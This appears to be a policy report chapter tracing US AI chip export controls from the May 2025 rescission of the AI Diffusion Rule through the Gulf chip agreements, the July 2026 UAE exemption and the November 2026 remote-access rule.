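On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS wrote that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." BIS did not respond to the previous administration's arguments about stolen models or about frontier training moving offshore.

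BIS planned to publish a regulation to formalize the rescission, and promised a replacement rule "in the future" without describing it. Meanwhile, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. He wanted to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" but did not name them.

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) notes that several news outlets had predicted the decision would coincide with President Trump's trip to the Middle East that week, when the administration also announced AI agreements with Gulf governments.

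### Unenforced but still on the books

To repeal the rule, BIS had to publish an amendment in the Federal Register, because a press release cannot change a regulation. It seems to have had an amendment ready. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025) reports that by May 7 BIS had sent a rescission notice to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major regulations. Yet BIS did not publish a repeal for another 18 months. Until then, the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights and the share limits all stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The copy of Supplement No. 10 that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 shows no amendment since January 2025.

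Non-enforcement had nearly the same effect on the 50 percent limit as repeal would have had. The limit applied only to companies with UVEU status, which they would have sought mainly to avoid the new license requirement in Tier 2. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, an American company could send any number of chips to its own data centers in Brazil or Malaysia without a license or UVEU status.

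Chips sent to the Gulf, by contrast, still needed a license under the 2023 controls, so UVEU status could still have been useful to an American company building in Abu Dhabi. The published text attached the 7 percent limit to that status. BIS did not mention the validated end user program in its press release, so a company could not tell from it whether BIS would still grant the status or insist on the limit.

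Lawyers had to work out which rules still applied. Baker McKenzie advised in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) that the announcement "appears to restore" the regulations to their earlier state for compliance purposes. The firm considered the control on model weights effectively gone.

That reading left a problem, because the AI Diffusion Rule had also loosened some controls. Companies had been able to use its new license exceptions since January 2025. For example, a server factory in Saudi Arabia might have been receiving chips under the exception for hardware manufacturers. The factory could keep using that exception if the published text still applied, but the exception no longer existed if the regulations had returned to their earlier state. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes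 similar uncertainty about parts of the rule that had only written older BIS guidance into the regulations.

Non-enforcement was also easier to reverse than a repeal. Kessler or a successor could have withdrawn the instruction at any time, including during the about two years it takes to build a large data center.

### The guidance of May 2025

BIS published three guidance documents on the same day as the announcement. They were not regulations, but WilmerHale points out that they could still trigger license requirements by giving exporters "knowledge". Many export controls depend on what a company knows about the buyer and the intended use. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a company that ignores a published BIS warning will find it hard to claim later that it did not know.

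#### Training models for Chinese companies

One of the documents dealt with training AI models for companies from Tier 3 destinations. BIS had said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

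BIS did not declare such rentals to be exports in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). It relied instead on existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and listed three activities that might require a license:

- **Supplying chips:** sending advanced chips to a cloud provider, or anyone else, that will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a Tier 3 destination.
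- **Changing their use:** turning chips already in a foreign data center over to such training.
- **Helping:** support, contract work or employment by a "US person", a term that includes American companies, that may assist the training.

In each case, BIS's condition was that the party had to know the model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company rented 10,000 chips to a Chinese retailer to train a shopping assistant. The policy statement would not have required a license unless someone involved knew of such a purpose. The difficult cases were customers with both commercial and military business. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind", and Baker McKenzie advised them to confirm that there was no prohibited use, not assume so because they had heard of none.

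A company that went ahead without a required license risked civil or criminal penalties. Even if a foreign company had not violated the regulations, BIS could also put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it.

Unlike the training restrictions in the AI Diffusion Rule, the policy statement had no threshold of 10^26 operations, so it could apply to a small model, and it did not restrict where an American developer trained its own models. Whether it applied depended on who the customer was and what the model was for. A Singaporean or Emirati developer could rent American chips for frontier training, a service that paragraph 7 would have barred validated companies from offering without permission. BIS described the guidance in its press release as covering both training and inference, but the policy statement itself covers only training.

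#### Smuggling and Huawei chips

The second document listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China. WilmerHale's examples include a customer that had bought no such chips before 2022, a large order to a home address, and a cloud provider that could not confirm its own customers were headquartered outside China. BIS also recommended checking that a data center had the infrastructure to run servers drawing more than 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts is enough for about 7,500 H100s at the ratio used earlier for Malaysia. A seller who followed this advice would do some of the vetting that BIS had planned to do through the validated end user program.

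The third document covered Chinese AI chips, in particular several of Huawei's Ascend models. BIS presumed that these chips had been made in violation of US export controls, because their production had probably involved American technology. Those controls have long forbidden anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know of such a violation. A data center in Malaysia that installed Ascend chips could therefore face US penalties. BIS exempted only people who obtained a chip to analyze it, for example by taking it apart.

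The companies that opposed the AI Diffusion Rule had warned that it would push other countries toward Huawei. BIS dropped the limits on American chips and, on the same day, made it legally risky to use the Chinese alternative.

### The replacement that never appeared

In the government's Spring 2025 regulatory agenda, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) listed a project called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (RIN 0694-AJ90). According to the description quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the rule's changes and issue a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. This plan was more limited than the complete repeal suggested by the project's title.

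BIS sent OIRA a rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason. The draft would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The rule BIS had stopped enforcing ten months earlier had the same basic requirement, so the draft was not obviously more streamlined.

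The plan also included a new way to bring computing power to the United States, by making some foreign buyers help pay for data centers there rather than limiting what American companies could place abroad. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, officials considered requiring the foreign country either to invest in American data centers or to give security guarantees, according to a document described by the Reuters reporter Freifeld (2026). A US official told Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft."

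### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

Non-enforcement caused the most trouble over a control that predated the AI Diffusion Rule. This 2023 control required a license to send advanced chips to any company, wherever located, that had its headquarters or parent in a Tier 3 country. BIS originally put the requirement in § 744.23 of the regulations. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the part covering the most powerful chips into § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement.

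The move became a problem when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, because the general requirement for a license to send Nvidia's most powerful chips to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia was now in a provision that officials had orders not to enforce. The requirement for less powerful controlled chips had stayed in § 744.23, so the published text restricted their export more clearly than that of the most powerful ones. Baker McKenzie had assumed in 2025 that § 744.23 still covered the most powerful chips, which was true only if non-enforcement had also reversed the move.

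An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on May 29, 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Its author argued that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips without restriction. On Sunday, May 31, BIS issued its guidance, stating that the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS now described its 2025 decision as covering only the rule's "new compliance requirements", which was narrower than Kessler's original instruction. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) accepts this distinction. Under its interpretation, BIS had stopped enforcing only the requirements based on a chip's destination, and only when the buyer had no Tier 3 headquarters or parent.

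Officials disagreed about whether the requirement had been clear. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that they argued over whether their policy had left a gap and whether companies had used that gap to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips companies exported during that year.

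BIS has the better argument about what it intended, since it had no reason in May 2025 to give Chinese subsidiaries freer access than they had before the AI Diffusion Rule. But companies had to follow the published text, and BIS took a year to explain how it was applying that text. According to Crowell & Moring, the guidance did not require operators of existing data centers to stop using or servicing their chips if they were acting consistently with the regulations, at least until further notice.

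### The repeal of November 19, 2026

BIS finally repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mainly about other matters. BIS released it in mid-November, and the Federal Register published it on November 19 as document 2026-23529. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, cites it as volume 91, pages 74970 to 74999. The regulation's identification number, RIN 0694-AK50, replaces the one on the 2025 agenda.

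Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's official term for AI. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

The table shows what happened to the main provisions, based on Morrison Foerster's and Gayed's accounts.

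| Provision of the AI Diffusion Rule | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement for advanced chips | Removed | The earlier requirements for certain groups of countries return, and the new rule adds five countries |
| ECCN 4E091 and the related rules on model weights made abroad | Removed | Developers can send closed models abroad without a license under this control |
| Red flag 28, on training models for foreign customers | Removed | Cloud providers no longer have this warning to check |
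| Exceptions for Tier 1 companies (AIA) and small orders (LPP) | Removed | Buyers that still need a license can no longer use them |
| List of Tier 1 countries | Removed | The regulations no longer have this group of favored partners |
| Exception for hardware manufacturers (ACM) | Kept | Eligible manufacturers can still receive chips without individual licenses |
| Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | Kept | US export law covers these foreign-made chips wherever they go |

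The foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide, but not every foreign-made chip needs a license. An advanced chip made in Taiwan and sent to Norway is subject to US export law, but its destination no longer triggers a license requirement. This worldwide reach makes it easier for BIS to add controls later, because it can require a license for another country without first extending US law to chips sent there.

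The repeal changed much less in practice than it did on paper, because companies had already gone 18 months without having to meet the rule's requirements. Gayed calls it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, which is true of the text. The repeal did settle which exceptions remained available, and it prevented later officials from reviving the location limits just by resuming enforcement.

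Gayed also reports that BIS removed the data center framework from § 748.15, the section that created universal and national validated status. He does not separately mention Supplement No. 10, which contained the share limits and the restrictions on training. Even if BIS left some of the supplement in the regulations, the share limits could no longer work as written. All three limits applied only to companies with universal validated status, and the 25 and 7 percent limits also depended on the list of Tier 1 countries, which BIS had deleted.

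The October 2024 version of the validated end user program, which had no share limits, was in the same section. If BIS removed the whole framework, as Gayed's description suggests, it also ended the arrangement that let approved data centers in the Gulf receive chips without a license for each shipment.

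## Licenses and government agreements after May 2025

After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, American companies could build data centers in Norway or Brazil without chip licenses. The 2023 license requirement still applied in the Gulf, where governments were planning some of the largest AI campuses outside the United States. Those campuses needed individual licenses to get their chips, and in practice the licenses depended on agreements between governments.

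### How a Gulf site got its chips

BIS policy since 2023 had been to presume approval of chip licenses for the Gulf states, but the Biden administration had slowed these approvals considerably. The Trump administration licensed no Nvidia AI chips for the United Arab Emirates until the two governments had an agreement and the UAE had begun to carry it out.

According to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), the governments reached their agreement in May 2025, but BIS issued the first licenses only after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. Later licenses would depend partly on how the investments progressed. The 2023 rule had no such condition, but BIS could apply one informally because nothing could ship without its approval.

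### The agreement with the UAE

President Trump and the Emirati president announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, two days after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt data center. The US Commerce Department's official summary of the agreement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, does not specify a number of chips.

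Malay Mail (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. One fifth would go to G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

Five hundred thousand Nvidia GB300 chips have about the same TPP as 1.9 million H100s, by the conversion Harithas used for the country allocation. The UAE could therefore have received in one year about 38 times what the AI Diffusion Rule allocated to a Tier 2 country for three years. G42's share alone, equal to about 379,000 H100s a year, exceeded the total that the rule would have let an NVEU own in 2027.

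The reported quota was also set in number of chips, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had set its limits in computing power, so the same 100,000 chips a year would give G42 more computing power with each new generation.

#### The share for American operators

The agreement limited foreign control of the campus much more than the campus's size. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two governments reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. G42 would build the campus, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers.

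Some critics objected that the plan would move AI infrastructure construction out of the United States. Lutnick replied, in a post quoted by The National (2025), that the department would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they worked with operators and cloud providers approved by the US government. This addressed concerns about who would control the chips, but not the critics' objection to building abroad.

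It is less clear who owns the advanced chips in the UAE than who operates them. White House AI adviser David Sacks said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of them. But at Stargate UAE, the first large site, the chips probably belong to G42 and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated such a site as G42's and applied the NVEU cap to it.

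#### The tie to investment in the United States

The UAE also promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This is the term of the agreement closest to the old 50 percent limit, since it requires at least one unit of computing power in the United States for each unit in the UAE. But the requirement applies to the UAE, not to the company that owns the chips, so Microsoft could expand in Abu Dhabi without adding any computing power in the United States.

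The promise may also be easy to keep. If an Emirati fund bought a small stake in a Texas data center that its developer would have built anyway, the UAE could say it had helped finance the center. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was already a founding investor in OpenAI's American Stargate project before the agreement.

The Star describes the link between investment and chips as one dollar invested for each dollar of chips. Under those terms, the money would not have to go into data centers. The UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, without dividing the sum among projects. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt at $37.9 billion, so five such phases would cost about $190 billion, less than a seventh of the pledge. If the UAE invests anything close to what it pledged, a dollar-for-dollar requirement will not limit the campus.

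The Star reports that the plan was at one point to approve about 100,000 advanced chips a year. The number later rose fivefold, and some US officials felt that the United States did not get enough in return, particularly on matters involving China.

### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia signed its own agreement, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, in Washington in November 2025. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* reports that it builds on the kingdom's advantages, including land. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) gives no chip volume or share for American operators. It mentions a Saudi pledge to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States, up from $600 billion in May, but does not tie the pledge to data centers or set a ratio between the two countries.

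Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a 100-megawatt data center that AMD, Cisco and the Saudi state-backed company Humain hope to expand to 1 gigawatt, and a 2-gigawatt cluster planned by Humain and the American developer Luma AI. Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026) reports that Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain that would run on Nvidia chips.

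### The licenses BIS granted

The volumes that BIS licensed in 2025 were much smaller than the announced plans. The table converts them into H100s by TPP and assumes that Microsoft calculated its A100 equivalents in the same way. (The A100, the chip before the H100, has a TPP of about 5,000.)

| Date of approval | Recipient | Licensed amount | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 20, 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 6,800 |
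| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| By October 2025 | Buyers in the UAE other than G42 | Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars | Not published |
| November 19, 2025 | G42, in the UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |
| November 19, 2025 | Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |

Microsoft published its own figures and said it was the first company to get such licenses for the UAE under the Trump administration. The October row may include Microsoft's September licenses. Harithas's estimate implies a price of roughly $25,000 per H100, which would make Microsoft's licenses worth about half a billion dollars, so BIS had probably approved orders from other companies too.

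The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the November approvals, which the department made conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the statement to November 19.

Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE would have been within the AI Diffusion Rule's limits. They were equivalent to about 26,000 H100s in total, which the 7 percent limit would have allowed for any company with the equivalent of at least about 370,000 worldwide. G42's approval was somewhat larger than the rule's limit for a National Validated End User (NVEU), which would have been 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 120,000 early in 2026. Until the middle of 2026, the individual licenses whose sizes are public therefore allowed American companies and G42 roughly as much as the abandoned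 limits would have.

Earlier on November 19, Humain had said that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. BIS approved 35,000, about 6 percent of that number. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, 50 of which will serve an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At the same power per chip, the 35,000 approved chips would need about 110 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the capacity of the data center Musk announced. The larger Saudi projects will need further approvals.

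### The UAE exemption of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS largely replaced individual licensing for the UAE with a list of approved companies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country out of the groups that trigger the chip license requirement, then kept the requirement for the UAE by name, with exceptions for approved recipients:

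- Emirati government agencies can receive advanced AI chips without a license, but state-owned companies cannot use this exception.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can receive them, as can their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42 can receive them until April 6, 2027.

The exemption has no cap on the number of chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Google could have placed at most 7 percent of its computing power in the UAE. Since July 2026, it has been able to place any share there without asking BIS. Companies not on the list, such as Anthropic and the neocloud CoreWeave, must get a license or ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce is supposed to decide requests to be added within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS also said it intended to look favorably on license applications involving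 MGX.

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the phrase, which might mean moving a headquarters, selling a majority of the shares or just setting up an American parent company. BIS was trying to change the nationality of the chips' owner, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips a foreign owner could have.

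The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly diplomatic and military reasons for the change. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. BIS asserted that the new access would not compromise the building of digital infrastructure in the United States, but included no condition to ensure this.

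### Training frontier models in the Gulf

Paragraph 7 of Supplement No. 10 to the AI Diffusion Rule limited the training of frontier models. Commerce's summary of the UAE agreement, its statement on the November approvals and the July 2026 exemption contain no similar limit. BIS could have put one in some individual licenses, whose conditions it does not normally publish. But companies on the July 2026 list no longer need a license, so BIS cannot impose such a limit on them through license conditions.

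Officials presented the campus mainly as a place to run models for customers. The Commerce Department described it as a regional platform for nearly half the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as the first international part of a plan to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world." If training achieves the share of the chips' rated speed assumed earlier, the finished 1-gigawatt site could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half.

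Egan (2025), who supported the Gulf partnerships, recommended in *Global Compute and National Security* that frontier training stay in the United States and its closest allies, while other partners receive less powerful, "subfrontier" computing. She named Australia and the United Kingdom as trusted frontier partners, and wanted safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the American lead in computing power. The published terms of the agreements do not separate frontier from subfrontier computing in this way. The UAE's promise to match its data centers with equivalent ones in the United States affects the overall lead, but it would not stop a lab from choosing Abu Dhabi for its largest training run.

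### Exporting American AI as a general policy

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan aimed to spread American AI abroad, and its approach to the location of computing within the United States was mainly to make data centers easier to build. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program.

Under the program, groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular countries, and the government can use financing and diplomacy to support the packages it selects. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as wanting "the entire world to be running on" American AI.

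Companies in the program still have to comply with export controls, so a package for Saudi Arabia needs the same license as any other shipment of chips there. The order changed what the government would promote and pay for, but not where companies could put their chips, and it set no minimum share for the United States.

For a time, officials considered adding a general rule to this policy. In early 2026, BIS drafted a worldwide licensing rule that would have set stricter conditions for larger orders. The table combines accounts by Capital Brief, Tom's Hardware and TrendForce, which all draw on Bloomberg's reporting.

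| Size of the order or cluster | What the draft would have required | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | A fairly simple review, with possible exemptions | Up to 3,800 |
| Larger clusters | Clearance before applying for a license, and possibly disclosure of business activities and visits by US officials | 3,800 to 760,000 |
| More than 200,000 GB300s owned by one company in one country | Negotiations with the host government, which would have to be an ally, make security commitments and invest in American AI | More than 760,000 |

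The draft set no ratio for the matching investment. The accounts also differ on whether the largest projects needed both investment and security commitments, as Bloomberg reported, or only one of the two, as Freifeld reported.

This draft would have treated countries very differently than the AI Diffusion Rule did. The rule's Tier 1 exception would have let an American company buy any number of chips for Norway, but under the draft the company would have needed clearance for a few thousand. A company in Brazil would have faced more paperwork for a small order but no fixed cap on a large one. The draft's top threshold was more than twice the 320,000 H100s that an NVEU could have owned in 2027 under the rule, so few projects would have reached it soon. TrendForce compares the threshold with the roughly 200,000 chips that the British company Nscale was planning to supply.

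According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on July 14, 2026, that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had withdrawn the draft four months before, and had issued the UAE exemption four days before. Morgan Lewis expected the exemption to become the template for other Gulf states and strategic partners.

### Where the largest sites stood in late 2026

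In late November 2026, Stargate UAE was still under construction. Epoch AI's satellite record of the site, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, shows two partly built buildings, no clear sign of work on others and no computing power in operation. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,000 megawatts of power for computing equipment in the first quarter of 2028, with computing power equal to about 2 million H100s.

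The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives an earlier date, promising the first 500 megawatts of the campus in 2026. It also reports that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country by May. The chips may not have been for Stargate, since Microsoft and others had licenses for their own data centers.

Stargate UAE could not have gone ahead in this form under the AI Diffusion Rule. If G42 owned the chips, the project would have more than six times the computing power that the rule allowed an NVEU in 2027. If an American company owned them, it would have needed a worldwide fleet of about 29 million H100-equivalents to meet the 14-to-1 fleet requirement, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

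In Saudi Arabia, Humain's 84-megawatt program with Nvidia was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. Three big American training campuses were already running by the end of 2025: OpenAI's site in Abilene, xAI's Colossus in Memphis and the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. The 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would be the largest outside the United States once complete, but by late 2026 only a small part was under construction.

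No leading American developer has announced that it trained a frontier model abroad. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because developers rarely disclose which data centers they use for training. The chips that BIS had licensed for Microsoft in the UAE could in theory have performed 10^26 operations in about four months, so training a frontier model there was technically possible. A much larger run in the Gulf would have been difficult before G42 and Humain installed the chips that BIS approved in November 2025.

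### Case-by-case decisions and fixed limits

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company could calculate its limits from an inventory of its chips, but after the repeal, a company operating in the Gulf had to guess what officials would decide. The first licenses for the UAE came about four months after its agreement, and G42's came about six months after it. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported that Microsoft announced its newest licenses in November 2025, even though President Trump had said the most advanced chips would stay in the United States.

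The July 2026 exemption gave eight American companies the certainty that individual licensing had lacked, but it gave G42 much less. G42's approval lapses in April 2027 unless BIS acts, almost a year before Epoch AI expects the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE to be complete. Nobody outside the government knows what G42 must do to qualify as American.

The AI Diffusion Rule was not fully predictable either. BIS had set no standard for approving frontier training in Tier 2 countries, and a new administration could drop the whole rule, as one later did.

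Deciding licenses individually gave the United States more bargaining power than the AI Diffusion Rule would have. BIS could withhold licenses until the UAE had specific investment plans, whereas a company that met the rule's percentage limit would not have had to offer anything more. The rule did let BIS double a country's allocation in return for assurances, but it offered far fewer chips than the UAE eventually secured.

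That advantage shrank once the United States gave its approval in advance. After July 2026, BIS could no longer delay a Microsoft or Google shipment to the UAE to speed up an Emirati investment. To block shipments, it would have had to amend the regulation and remove a company from the list, which would have hurt an American business as much as the UAE. The expiry date for G42 and Core42 kept some pressure on the companies that Washington most wanted to change.

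CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* suggests that the two Gulf partnerships could serve as prototypes for later agreements. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy." But other governments can copy only the parts they can see. BIS published the Diffusion Rule's percentages, country allocation and company caps in January 2025, and anyone could check the arithmetic or send comments. The best-known figures in the UAE agreement, 500,000 chips a year with a fifth going to G42, come from anonymous sources. A US official declined to tell The Star the value of the first licensed shipments or the matching investment.

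The July 2026 exemption was more transparent, because BIS had to publish the names of the approved companies. But BIS issued it as a final rule without asking for comments, and did not promise to publish how many chips the companies would send. It expects the whole rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, so it will have fewer records of what goes to the UAE. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, every UVEU would have had to report its chips by location twice a year. Outsiders now depend on satellite images and voluntary company disclosures, which Epoch AI uses to estimate the capacity of Stargate UAE.

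## The November 2026 rule and what the law now requires by location

The remote-access rule applies worldwide, unlike the Gulf agreements, which covered particular governments and companies. BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and put it into force three days later. It repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and added two controls. Suppliers now need a license to send chips to foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need a license to send advanced chips to five more countries, unless the recipient is American.

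BIS writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where its earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". BIS explains in a footnote that the change follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The change is only in wording, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is the kind of chip BIS has controlled since 2022, and the controls do not depend on whether any model is smarter than people.

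### The Megaspeed affair

The week before the release, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that he had come under scrutiny for his ties to a Chinese executive, the former head of Megaspeed International. The Singapore company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and it also sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the executive, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

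Diverting chips to China had been illegal since 2022, but renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies was generally legal. The two new controls roughly match these problems. The license requirement for five countries is meant to stop diversion, and the data center control covers rentals.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, since BIS had already asked for comments on remote access in 2023. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department push back on criticism.

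The Bureau of Industry and Security did not explain its unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It still issued the rule in its own name and listed its own officials as contacts. The White House may have taken over a subject on which the Commerce Department was under attack, or Commerce may have wanted others to share responsibility for a rule likely to annoy Beijing. President Trump left for Asia the day the rule was released, expecting to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026.

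### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

The first control, in the new § 744.24 of the regulations, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will be used in a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from Tier 3 destinations. A company counts as Tier 3 if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those destinations. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s.

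The control can apply to a foreign data center in any country. A data center in Norway or Japan, for example, now falls under it if enough of its computing power goes to Chinese customers. Johnson describes the new restrictions as applying to data centers in the arms-embargoed countries, but BIS already restricted chips for data centers there.

Suppose a Norwegian operator has 20,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. As Morrison Foerster describes the control, it applies to new chips that will be used in a data center that exceeds the threshold. The operator's next shipment would need a license, even if all the new chips were for a Norwegian bank. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

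The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But BIS wanted to prevent the use of computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so a Chinese company that only ran finished models on 1,000 rented H100s could also put a data center over the threshold.

#### How to count

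TPP measures the capacity of chips, not how long someone uses them, so renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend appears to count as much as renting them for a year.

It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rented 100 H100s, the total would exceed the threshold, but no single customer would. A cautious operator would use the total, especially since BIS calls the figure an "aggregate".

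BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, sites count as linked if a network lets them operate as one, pooling their capacity, spreading work among themselves and copying data to each other. Three linked buildings that each provided Chinese companies with 500 H100s would total 1,500, about twice the threshold. If the buildings merely had the same owner, BIS would count them separately, and each would be below the threshold.

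This could matter a lot to large cloud companies, which often connect distant sites to move work between them. If BIS treated a company's data centers in Malaysia and Germany as linked, chips going to Germany could need a license because of Chinese customers in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and how sites are added up key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated data centers. That would give it 14,000 chips, but training one model on them would be difficult because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data. Connecting the sites closely enough to do that might also make them count as "linked".

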